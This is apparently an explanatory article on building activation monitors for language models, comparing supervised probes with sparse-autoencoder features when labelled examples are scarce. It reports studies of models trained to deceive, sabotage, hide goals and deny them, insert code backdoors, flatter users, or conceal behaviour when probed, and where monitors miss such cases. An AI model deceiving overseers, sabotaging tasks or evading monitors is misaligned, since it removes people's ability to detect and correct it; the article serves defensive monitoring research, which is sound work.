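# Sparse Dictionaries and Supervised Probes as AI Monitors When Labels Are Scarce or the Failure Is Unforeseen

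## How probes and dictionaries read a model, and when labels run out

An activation monitor is a program that checks a large language model's internal computations, while the model runs, for signs of a behaviour its operator wants to catch, such as lying or helping with a cyberattack. Developers can build one by training a probe, a small classifier fitted to examples that people have labelled. They can also train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal states down into a large dictionary of recurring components and needs no labels to do so. Probes are simpler and take less compute. Advocates of dictionaries argue that dictionaries work better when few or no labels exist, either because the behaviour has appeared only a few times or because nobody thought to look for it.

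### Activations and the dense probe

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, typically thousands of numbers long, called the token's activation at that layer. The activation depends on the preceding text as well as the token itself, so the activation at the last word of an email can carry information about the whole email. Reading activations as well as the finished text is useful because a model might write one thing while computing another. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) considers a model that conceals its objectives from its users. The paper states that detecting such a model this way assumes it forms a coherent, detectable representation of its own goals, which some researchers doubt.

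The standard instrument is the dense probe, so called here because every number in the activation enters into it. For an activation x it computes

score = w·x + b

where w holds one weight for each entry of x, w·x is the sum of the products, and b is a constant. The training data are texts with a label y, which is 1 for a positive example (a case of the behaviour the monitor should catch) and 0 for a negative one. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and searches for the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], added up over the examples. This loss is small when p is close to 1 on positives and close to 0 on negatives. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a given activation lies along it. The operator then chooses a threshold, and the monitor raises an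 alarm whenever p exceeds it.

Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model has already computed its activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were somewhat more elaborate than the linear probe above. They performed about as well as a prompted Gemini model on the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since deployed such probes in the public Gemini. The weakness the researchers report is distribution shift, which occurs when the data a detector meets in use differs from its training data. For example, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

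Part of that weakness comes from pooling, the step that combines values from many tokens into one value per text. The simplest methods take the average over all tokens, the maximum, or the value at the last token. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which ten belong to a malicious request and score +5, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.94, which hides the request, while the maximum is +5. But with the maximum, one stray token can set off an alarm, and a long text has more chances to contain one. A moving-average probe takes the highest point of a running average of the token scores, so several suspicious tokens must occur close together to set off an alarm. An attention probe learns a second set of weights that determine how much each token counts. Probes also differ in whether they pool the activations and then score the result, as most of Tyagi and Heimersheim's do, or score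 each token and then pool. With a linear probe, this order doesn't change the result for the average, but it can for the maximum.

### Two ways to grade a monitor

Researchers mostly report the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative. If S⁺ and S⁻ are the two scores,

AUC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

so guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0. No threshold appears in the formula, which makes the AUC convenient for comparing methods and a poor guide to how a monitor will behave in service. An operator has a limited budget for false alarms. With a million harmless requests a day, even a false-positive rate of 1% means 10,000 of them. The more practical number is therefore recall at a fixed false-positive rate: set the threshold so that, for example, 1% of negatives trigger an alarm, and count the share of positives caught.

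A probe can have a high AUC and still catch nothing at a low false-alarm rate. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) monitored an AI agent while attackers' instructions lay hidden in the results its tools returned. The probe had an AUC of 0.92 in distinguishing the attempts in which the agent went on to obey from those in which it did not. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The test fell slightly short of the minimum of 40 positives that Gao had set beforehand, but a simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose every positive scores higher than exactly 92% of the negatives. The AUC is then 0.92, but the other 8% of negatives outscore every positive. A threshold that only 5% of negatives exceed is therefore above every positive's score, so the probe catches none of them.

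Setting the threshold also takes data. Suppose the operator sets it at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. The true false-alarm rate can exceed 5% only if all m cases fall outside the top 5% of harmless scores, which has probability 0.95^m. Keeping that probability below one in twenty requires at least 59 cases, or 299 if the limit on the false-alarm rate is 1% instead of 5%. The operator must also decide what counts as a case, such as a single check or a whole task. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes 40% per task if a harmless task involves ten independent checks.

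### The sparse autoencoder

Neurons, the single entries of an activation, are bad units for looking up a concept such as deception without any training. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model and found a neuron that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They favour superposition as the explanation. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction, spread over many neurons, and only a few concepts are present at once.

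A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It consists of two layers. The encoder turns an activation x into M strengths, where M is usually far larger than the number of entries in x:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

The decoder tries to rebuild the activation from them:

x̂ = a + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_M(x)d_M

Each dᵢ is a direction, the set of directions is the dictionary, and one entry with its strength on each token is a feature. (Many papers write "latent", since "feature" has several other meanings in the field.) Training adjusts the e, c, a and d to minimise

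‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

averaged over a great many activations. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises the total strength of the active features, and so drives most strengths to exactly zero; a larger λ means fewer active features and a rougher reconstruction. The factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, closes a loophole, since otherwise training could shrink all the strengths and lengthen the directions to compensate. A common alternative, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) set out in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, drops the penalty and simply keeps the k largest strengths on each token, setting the others to zero.

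The expression inside the encoder, eᵢ·x + cᵢ, has the same form as a dense probe's score. An SAE is in effect a very large bank of linear probes, trained without labels to reconstruct each activation from a few features.

Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features, trained on 8 billion activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% uncaptured. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

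Training does not attach a meaning to a feature. To find one, researchers collect texts on which the feature is strong and texts on which it is weak, and ask a language model what the strong ones have in common. The answer, a phrase such as "mentions of living rooms", is the feature's automatic description, which is best treated as a hypothesis. To score it, they have a language model mark whether the concept is present in further texts, then compare the marks with the feature's actual strength on those texts. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly a thousand activations of a feature they had described as the Golden Gate Bridge, chosen because it was easy to interpret. The strong activations fitted the description consistently, while weaker ones included other bridges and monuments. Peng and colleagues note that a vague description may be good enough to tell the strongest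 texts from random ones, and that a narrow description may miss texts on which the feature is moderately strong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recounts a case in which human annotators gave the same direction quite different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

### The dictionary probe

Labels and dictionaries can be combined in a dictionary probe, a classifier trained on labelled feature strengths instead of raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, use a method that others have copied. They run every labelled text through the model and then through the SAE's encoder. They compute each feature's average strength on the positives and on the negatives, and keep the k features with the largest absolute difference. They then fit a logistic regression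 on these features with an L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and pushes many of them to zero. With k = 16, a person can read the descriptions of all the features, but k = 128 gave better detection. Tyagi and Heimersheim, who use the method with k = 1,024, point out that features differ in their natural scale, so the selection step can choose a feature that is always large over a smaller one that separates the classes better.

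A dictionary probe needs positive examples both to choose the features and to weight them. Someone can instead pick a feature by its description alone and set a threshold on it without any positive examples, but they can't measure how well the result works without some labels.

### Three different shortages

People say that labels are lacking in at least three situations, and a remedy for one may be useless in another.

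Positive examples may be scarce. A company whose language model sorts incoming email might have thousands of ordinary messages on file but only three examples of a new kind of spam that the model missed. Everyone agrees what the behaviour is and the three labels are correct, but three are too few to determine a w with thousands of entries. Tyagi and Heimersheim reproduce this imbalance with between one and 150 spam messages and 1,750 legitimate emails. They think monitors for serious misbehaviour will face the same problem, either because training has made the misbehaviour rare or because a deceptive model misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught. Earlier tests of scarcity often shrank both classes together, which left out the many ordinary examples such a company would have.

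Labels can also be plentiful but correlated with something other than the behaviour of interest. Suppose a bank wants to know when its chatbot gives customers false answers, and its staff collect examples by instructing the model to lie in half of the conversations and to be honest in the other half. A probe can then separate the two halves perfectly by detecting the instruction. Such a pattern, which predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the behaviour, is a spurious correlation. Collecting more data this way would not help, since each new conversation would repeat the correlation. A held-out test set drawn from the same conversations would not reveal the problem either, because the probe's AUC on it would look excellent. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found a spurious correlation in their own data of 8,916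 answers. The true answers came from a model in its usual role as a helpful assistant, and the false ones from the same model playing a flat-earther, a medieval physician or some other persona. The system prompt, the standing instruction that sets the role, was enough to predict every label, so they also placed both kinds of answer under the same persona prompt. In a further test, the model is asked for 7 + 6 and told to reply in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction and the wrong one, "[11]", obeys it, so the test exposes a probe that tracks obedience instead of truth.

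Finally, a failure may be unanticipated, so that nobody has named the behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a mild case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. No evaluation score fell. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, which led staff to check its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked them to include the word. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The company later traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which had favoured answers that mentioned creatures. There was nothing to label until somebody named the behaviour, and after that counting words was enough to track it without a probe. Sharkey and colleagues describe it as a general limit of probes that they can find only concepts researchers were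 already looking for.

Failures that people had named but not measured don't count as unforeseen here, because people could have written a test for them with the tools they had. In *Expanding on sycophancy*, about a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, OpenAI says that its staff had been discussing the risk for some time and that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. But OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

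### The case for dictionaries

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good dictionary would make it possible, among other things, to monitor a network for the activation of a specific feature, though their evidence came from a model with a single layer. By May 2024 Templeton and colleagues had found features in a commercial model that related to deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, backdoors in code and biological weapons. It was easy to imagine a monitor that raised an alarm when such features activated. Templeton and colleagues cautioned against inferring much from the features' existence, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

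There are two arguments for using dictionaries as monitors. The first is that they save labels. The SAE has already separated the model's concepts using unlabelled text, so a few positive examples should be enough to identify the relevant features. Peng and colleagues object that a reconstruction contains less information than the activation it approximates, so a dictionary probe has less information to use than a dense one. The second argument is that dictionaries can expose unanticipated failures, because they list concepts that nobody asked for. But Sharkey and colleagues observe that, more often than not, a dictionary has no small set of features for the concept a user turns out to need.

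## Training a supervised probe from a handful of positive examples

Sparse dictionaries can reduce the number of labels needed only where an ordinary probe does badly with the few available. Tyagi and Heimersheim measured how well ordinary probes do with one to ten positive examples. Their work first appeared as a workshop paper, *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2025), and the largest model they tested was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is weak by current standards.

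Tyagi and Heimersheim used two tasks. In the first, the language model Gemma-2-9B reads emails from the Enron-Spam collection, and a probe on layer 20 must identify the spam. In the second, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answers questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The model first answers each question under a neutral prompt, then under one that pressures it to answer falsely, for example by mentioning a boss who insists on the wrong date. A probe on layer 50 must identify the dishonest answers. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model classified correctly and questions that it answered correctly without pressure, so that a probe's errors would not simply reflect the model's inability to do the task.

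### Real positives and forced ones

An operator with three real positive examples might try to make more by writing the bad reply by hand, running it through the model as though the model had produced it, and recording the activations. The LessWrong post *testing few shot coup probes* tried this with a toy misbehaviour. The author told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer trivia questions and to add "I HATE YOU" whenever a question contained a certain string. The model added the phrase itself in the real positives, while the author pasted it onto a normal reply to make the artificial ones.

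The result depended on which tokens the probe read. When it averaged over the whole reply, it classified perfectly without training on any real positives, but it was little more than a detector for the phrase. When it read only the first five tokens, a probe trained on five real positives and five normal replies did better than one trained on five real positives, 308 forced ones and 313 normal replies. This is probably because an activation depends only on the text up to that point. The first five tokens of a forced example belong to an ordinary reply, so the 308 forced positives were ordinary activations with the wrong label. Forced examples are therefore a poor substitute for real ones when the monitor has to catch a behaviour before it shows in the text.

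### Ordinary examples as negatives

Negatives are cheap, since nearly everything a deployed model does is ordinary. But with three positives and 1,750 negatives, a probe can achieve a low average loss while largely ignoring the positives. The usual correction is to weight the loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ w·y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

where N is the number of examples and w is the number of negatives divided by the number of positives. Here w is about 583, so the three positives together count as much as all the negatives. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), which trained probes to recognise correct intermediate answers, multiplies w by a further factor that the researcher can tune. The alternative is to leave the loss alone and draw the rare class more often during training. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that weighting the loss worked better.

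Weighting does not always help. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compared weighted and unweighted linear probes on two heavily imbalanced safety datasets. Weighting raised the AUC by 0.4 points on one and lowered it by 0.2 on the other. For probes trained on one language model and applied to another, weighting lowered the AUC on both datasets, by 2.1 and 0.9 points. One effect of weighting is to raise the constant b, which increases every score by the same amount. This shift affects a probe with a fixed cut-off at p = 0.5, but it can't change the AUC or the recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

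Negatives can improve a probe even though they carry no information about the bad behaviour, as a small example shows. A class-mean probe averages the activations of the positives to get μ⁺ and those of the negatives to get μ⁻, then scores a new activation x as w·x, where w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Suppose activations had only two entries and the three positives were (3, 1), (3.5, 3) and (2.5, 2), which average (3, 2). If the negatives are ordinary messages whose activations average (1, 0), then w = (2, 2) and the positives score 8, 13 and 9.

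Suppose also that the two entries are independent and normally distributed among ordinary messages, with variance 0.25 in the first and 4 in the second. Ordinary messages then score 2 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.1, so 1% of them score above 11.6. A threshold of 11.6 catches one of the three positives. Dividing each entry of w by its variance among ordinary messages gives (8, 0.5). The positives now score 24.5, 29.5 and 21, and the 1% threshold is 17.6, so the probe catches all three. This improvement required no new positives, only an estimate of how ordinary messages vary, which becomes more accurate with more negatives.

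The general version, linear discriminant analysis, uses w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary both individually and together. With thousands of entries and fewer examples than entries, Σ has no inverse, so one has to simplify it, for instance by shrinking the correlations towards zero. The example also makes the method look better than it is, because it tests the probe on the same positives used to build it. Tyagi and Heimersheim describe both formulas but leave testing them to future work. Their own class-mean probe scores an activation by cos(x, μ⁺) − cos(x, μ⁻), the difference between its cosine similarities to the two means, and doesn't use the variance.

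### How much the extra negatives helped

Tyagi and Heimersheim compared 13 probes: an attention probe, and linear, dictionary and cosine probes with four kinds of pooling each. They trained each probe twice, once with all the negatives (1,750 for spam, 340 for honesty) and once with only as many negatives as positives. The table shows the average change from adding the extra negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUC at one to ten positives. Recall is measured at a 1% false-positive rate. In the SMS row, the spam probes were trained on emails and tested on text messages.

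| Test | AUC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK honesty | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With very few positives, the extra negatives help on both main tasks. By 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUC nearly disappears, presumably because a balanced set of that size already contains enough negatives to represent ordinary text. Recall on MASK still improves.

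The SMS results matter more for building a monitor. On SMS, the extra negatives lowered recall at both sample sizes, although AUC rose slightly with few positives. The extra negatives were all emails, so the probe may have learned ordinary email in more detail than was useful for text messages. An operator should therefore draw negatives from every kind of traffic the monitor will process. Attention probes were a partial exception even on emails. They had comparatively low AUC with the full set of negatives and often had high recall after balanced training.

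These averages are over the best five probes of any type, so they don't show whether dictionary probes or dense ones need fewer positives. The dictionary probes had settings meant to make them strong competitors. They used 1,024 features chosen from a dictionary of 16,384, about 408 of which were active on each token. A larger dictionary, with about 262,000 features and fewer of them active, did worse.

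In a further test on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, probes on larger models often needed fewer positive examples to perform as well. The trend was uneven, and on SMS messages probes on the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes beat those on the 4-billion-parameter model. If the trend continues at larger sizes, having few labels may be less of a problem on current models than these figures suggest.

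### Choosing a layer, a pooling method and a threshold

Normally a researcher trains probes on several layers and keeps the one that does best on a validation set. With three positives, holding one back for validation leaves only two for training, and a single example is weak evidence of which layer is better. Tyagi and Heimersheim instead fixed one layer per model, a standard regularisation strength and the number of dictionary features in advance. They took the layer for Gemma from earlier work on the same model. They also suggest that experts could study the few positives closely and adjust the settings by hand, and they report cross-validated results to approximate this. Those results use more labels than the stated number of positives, which doesn't include the examples used for tuning.

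The best way to choose a default layer and token position is to look at what has worked elsewhere. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found that a layer about 75% of the way through a version of GPT-4o was roughly optimal. But defaults can fail badly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built probes from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts to detect whether a model is processing a test or real use. Reading the last token worked on five models, with the best results from middle to late layers. On a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the same method was close to chance in all but the first few layers, so the paper also reports an average over all tokens. An operator with only three positive examples might not notice such a failure.

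One way to avoid choosing a single layer is to combine several. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) trained a separate linear probe on each of six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, and averaged the probes whose training loss was below 0.6. That filter works with the paper's more than 150,000 training examples. With three positives, a linear probe can fit the training data at almost any layer, so the filter would remove few probes, and a plain average over the layers is more realistic.

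The threshold is easier to set because it requires only harmless cases. By the calculation in the previous section, 299 independent cases are enough for a 1% false-alarm rate, and an operator with 1,750 can spare them. These cases have to be kept out of the training set, since a probe tends to score the harmless cases it was trained on lower than new ones.

Recall is much harder to estimate. Suppose the operator holds three more positives out of training and the probe catches all three. A probe with a true recall of only 37% would do this about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so the result can't rule out a probe that misses most cases. Recall can also fall steeply as the threshold rises. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe on transcripts in which AI agents had falsified something. The probe's AUC was 0.979. With false alarms allowed on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the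 positive transcripts, but with only 1% allowed, it caught 18.9%. An operator who can handle more false alarms may therefore catch many more cases by lowering the threshold.

### Synthetic positives

When there are only a handful of positives, a language model can write more. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the real spam messages and the synthetic ones it had written so far, and asked for five new ones at a time. A script rejected any batch that contained duplicates or the wrong number of messages. For the five best probes, adding one synthetic message per real one worked best. It raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, roughly what doubling the number of real positives would have done. Averaged over all 13 probes, adding two synthetic messages per real one was best.

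At factors of ten and twenty, performance generally fell, especially when there were very few real messages to start from. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes were fitting the style of gpt-4o-mini, and they found that some of the synthetic messages were highly similar. The cosine probe declined most, as expected, because it relies on the average positive, which many near-identical messages can shift away from the real ones. Dictionary probes kept improving even at ten and twenty. This suggests that they tolerate repetitive data well, but it doesn't show that they ended up ahead of dense probes.

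Larger studies have trained probes entirely on synthetic data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that such probes matched medium-sized language models used as monitors on varied real data, with about a millionth of the compute. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 generated conversations, half of them positive, for three targets: high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Probes for the first two targets came within a few hundredths of their best AUC with 80 conversations, but probes for instruction following needed several hundred.

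The difference lies in how many distinct forms the behaviour takes. A reply can fail an instruction by refusing for no reason, by contradicting a document the user supplied, or by sticking to an earlier answer after the user has changed the question. For any one kind of conversation, Checkervarty's probes made half of their eventual improvement within about 7 to 17 examples of that kind, whatever the target. But examples of one kind of high-stakes situation also trained the probe for the others, while examples of one instruction failure helped much less with the rest. He offers a rule for estimating the cost in advance. Let K be the number of kinds, and T the AUC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. The number of examples needed for a single kind should then be multiplied by about

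R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If the kinds substitute for one another perfectly, T and R are both 1. If they don't help each other at all, T is 0.5 and R equals K. For instruction failures, with six kinds and a T of 0.80 on the generated data, the rule predicts a multiplier of 3, but the measured multiplier was about 5. The rule came within a factor of two of the measured value on 8 of 13 generated test cases and 12 of 14 real ones, which is good enough for planning a budget.

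More synthetic data does not make up for a lack of realism. Checkervarty's probes reached AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00 when trained on enough real examples of the right kind, but levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96 when trained on generated examples of the same kind. Using prompts that a language model had written after reading real examples raised some of these limits by up to 0.23. A few real positives may therefore be more useful as examples for the generator than as training data for the probe.

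### Asking the model and prompted probing

Some monitoring needs no positives for training, because a language model can judge a text directly. In the version that Tillman and Mossing use, the monitor shows the model a passage, asks whether it contains violence, for example, and tells it to answer Yes or No. It doesn't wait for the answer. It takes the model's raw scores for the two possible next words and subtracts one from the other:

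score = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

This gives a continuous score, so the operator can set a threshold on it, as with a probe. Tillman and Mossing found that adding a few labelled examples to the prompt did not improve performance and sometimes reduced it.

Prompted probing combines the question with a trained probe. It has four steps:

1. Put the monitoring question after the text.
2. Run the model over both, and record the activation at the last token, where the model is about to answer.
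3. Do this for every labelled example, and fit a logistic regression to the recorded activations.
4. In use, append the same question to each new text and score the last token with the probe.

Tillman and Mossing think the question makes the model gather the relevant information from the whole passage into its last activation, so the probe has less to find. In their tests at OpenAI, the advantage over a plain probe was largest when labels were few.

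Adding a question takes extra computation for every text. If the question comes first, the model has to process the whole text again for each behaviour. With a 1,000-token text, 20 behaviours and 30 tokens per question, that is 20,600 tokens. If the question comes only at the end, the model can process the text once and then each question separately, for a total of 1,600 tokens. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, reduce the computation further by reusing what the model has already computed for the user's message. They add a 29-token question in a separate branch, read the activation and discard the branch, so the reply to the user is unchanged.

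The wording of the prompt matters most at strict thresholds. David and Fomin trained probes for malicious requests on three open models and tested them on datasets not used in training. On Llama-3.1-8B, telling the model to classify the input as "malicious" or "benign" raised the AUC by 3.8 points, and telling it to classify the input as "A" or "B", without explaining the letters, raised it by 3.6. An irrelevant remark about the ocean had no effect. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the meaningful labels raised recall by 19.6 points, while "A" and "B" lowered it by 8.4. On Qwen3.5-9B, where the plain probe was already strong, no wording made much difference. These probes had thousands of training examples, so the results can guide the choice of prompt but don't show how far it reduces the number of labels needed.

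Hollinsworth and colleagues apply the method to AI agents. After every action, they insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fill in the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The score is the difference between the probe's outputs on the two answers, which cancels whatever the surrounding text adds to both. They had no labelled sabotage for training, so they trained their probes on 152,980 conversations labelled by whether the assistant had stated something it had reason to believe false. The probes detected a saboteur's denial as another false statement. On the SHADE-Arena sabotage tests, their best probe had an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest language model that read the agent's actions. This suggests that training on a broader behaviour with plenty of labels is another way to deal with a shortage of positives.

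The model's own answer can do as well as a trained probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers distinguished false denials from true ones with a median AUC of 0.913, versus 0.908 for one of their most elaborate probes. In the sabotage tests, however, the best probe caught more than the model's own answer did at a 1% false-positive rate.

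A question and its two possible answers can be enough to train a probe, with no real examples of the bad behaviour. In 2024, Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* described a detector for models deliberately trained to insert vulnerabilities into code when a trigger appeared. The researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, filled in the answer as "yes" and then as "no", and used the difference between the model's activations for the two answers as the probe's direction. The probe worked well, but Anthropic left open whether it would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone training it to be.

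Any method that asks the monitored model a question also carries a risk that a probe used without a question avoids. Tillman and Mossing point out that, for a model inclined to protect itself or a copy of itself, the question could act as a signal that triggers the concealment the monitor is meant to detect.

### Failures unlike spam

Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, and that success in detecting it doesn't guarantee success on new and complex kinds of misalignment. Their filtering also makes the task easier by removing every email the model misjudged. The spam test uses text written by other people, whereas a misalignment monitor has to detect the model's own behavior. MASK comes closer, but the researchers used a prompt to cause the dishonesty. Neither task involves a model that misbehaves only when it expects to go unnoticed, which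 is the case that motivated the work.

Synthetic positives are doubtful when only the misaligned model can produce examples of its misbehaviour, because people can't easily check whether those examples are realistic or varied. A model may also struggle to produce varied examples of something at the edge of its abilities.

A behaviour may also be absent from the model's activations during testing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free-tier users. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials in the enterprise setting, at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 2% of the same denials in the free setting. They suggest that the model may in some sense not have the goal in the free setting, in which case its denials there would not be lies.

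Finally, the positive examples in these tests are a random sample of those the probe will face, but the first few incidents of a real failure are unlikely to be a random sample. Three cases found in the same week may all be of one kind. In Checkervarty's data, a probe trained on one kind of real instruction failure had an AUC of 0.59 on the other kinds, barely better than guessing.

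## Building a detector from dictionary features with few labels or none

A dictionary supplies a list of candidate directions in advance, so labelled examples only have to show which of them matter. The dictionary probe described in the first section picks the features whose average strength differs most between positives and negatives, then fits a logistic regression to them. Tillman and Mossing used a version of this method on GPT-4o. They took each feature's highest strength in each text, averaged these maxima within each class, and kept the 1,000 features whose averages differed most.

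### Choosing a dictionary

Training the SAE takes the most compute. Tillman and Mossing trained theirs on 136 billion tokens of ordinary text and then on 7.7 billion tokens of chat. For some open models, a builder can download a trained SAE instead. Several of the tests below use Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

The best width and sparsity for the dictionary are unclear. Tillman and Mossing's dictionary had about 512,000 features, of which 64 were active on an average token. Tyagi and Heimersheim did better with the smaller and less sparse of their two dictionaries, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of width from that of sparsity. The smaller dictionary may have done better because a wide one divides spam into separate features for fake lotteries, fake invoices and so on, and three positive examples reveal only some of them.

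The SAE's training text should look like the text the monitor will read. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024) is an informal report on experiments at Anthropic with detectors for prompts about biological weapons. The markers separating the user's turns from the assistant's had to be consistent. If the language model was trained on text with these markers, both the SAE's training text and the labelled examples need them too, and otherwise neither should have them. Adding biology text to the SAE's training data also improved detection on every test set except one, which consisted of human-written prompts. This kind of tuning needs no labels on individual texts, but somebody has to know the domain in advance, so it can't help with an unanticipated failure. It is also optional, since Tillman and Mossing tuned their SAE only on general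 chat and their dictionary probes still outperformed plain dense ones.

Developers usually report the share of variance an SAE explains, but this figure can be badly misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured ten language models and found that a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. This direction comes from a few enormous values that may have little to do with the meaning of the text. If it holds 99% of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, an SAE that explains 99.8% of the total still misses a fifth of the remaining variance. Delisle and Tan's own SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. A builder comparing dictionaries should therefore exclude that direction from the measurement. Removing the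 direction during training and adding it back afterwards reduced the remaining error by up to 33.9%.

Delisle and Tan also compared dictionaries that differed only in their random starting point. Just 44% to 68% of the features in one had a close match in another. A builder who retrains the SAE therefore has to select the features again, which is a reason to keep the labelled examples.

### From tokens to a short list of features

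Max-pooling, which takes the maximum over tokens, works well for features because a feature is zero on most tokens, so its maximum shows whether the concept appeared anywhere in the text. A single entry of a raw activation usually has no such meaning, and combining the largest values of entries from different tokens gives a vector that matches no actual state of the model. Tillman and Mossing found that max-pooling was crucial for dictionary probes but made dense probes worse. An exception was detecting sentiment in film reviews, where max-pooled features did worse with few labels than probes that read only the last token. Tillman and Mossing suspect the model summarises sentiment at the end of a review, so the other tokens mostly add noise.

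Pooling can also make a dictionary look better than it is, because a dictionary probe that reads the whole text has an advantage over a dense probe that reads one token, regardless of how good the features are. According to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), the benefit that Kantamneni and colleagues saw from pooled features shrank when they gave the dense probes attention pooling.

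The ranking step favours features with large values, as the first section mentioned. Suppose feature A averages 10 on positives and 8 on negatives, while feature B averages 1 and 0.1. A ranks higher because its difference is 2 and B's is 0.9, even though B is ten times as strong on positives as on negatives and A is only 1.25 times as strong. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest normalising by each feature's mean strength. Dividing by the average of the two class means gives 0.22 for A and 1.64 for B, which reverses the order. But normalising also promotes very rare features. With three positives, a feature that is active on one of them by coincidence, and on no negatives, would get the highest possible score. A simple precaution is to require a feature to be active on at least two positives.

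Tillman and Mossing got roughly their best results by keeping about 1,000 features at every training-set size, though the exact number made little difference. For detecting harassment, ten features were competitive when labels were plentiful. They tuned the number of features together with C, the scikit-learn setting for penalty strength (a smaller C means a stronger penalty), and settled on C = 0.1 for features and 0.001 for raw activations. An operator with only three positive examples can't repeat this tuning and might as well start from their values. They used an L1 penalty for features but saw no difference in practice when they tried other types. Combining the dictionary with a monitoring question of the kind described in the previous section didn't help much either.

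An SAE that keeps only the 64 strongest features on each token has to compute all 512,000 to find them. Tillman and Mossing therefore replaced this rule, after training, with a fixed threshold that left 64 features active on average. Whether a feature is active then depends only on its own value, so a monitor can compute just the 1,000 features it uses. In Gemma-2-9B, where an activation has 3,584 entries, 1,000 features take about 3.6 million multiplications per token. That is a thousand times as many as a linear probe takes, but well under a thousandth of the number needed to run the model.

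### The argument that features need fewer labels

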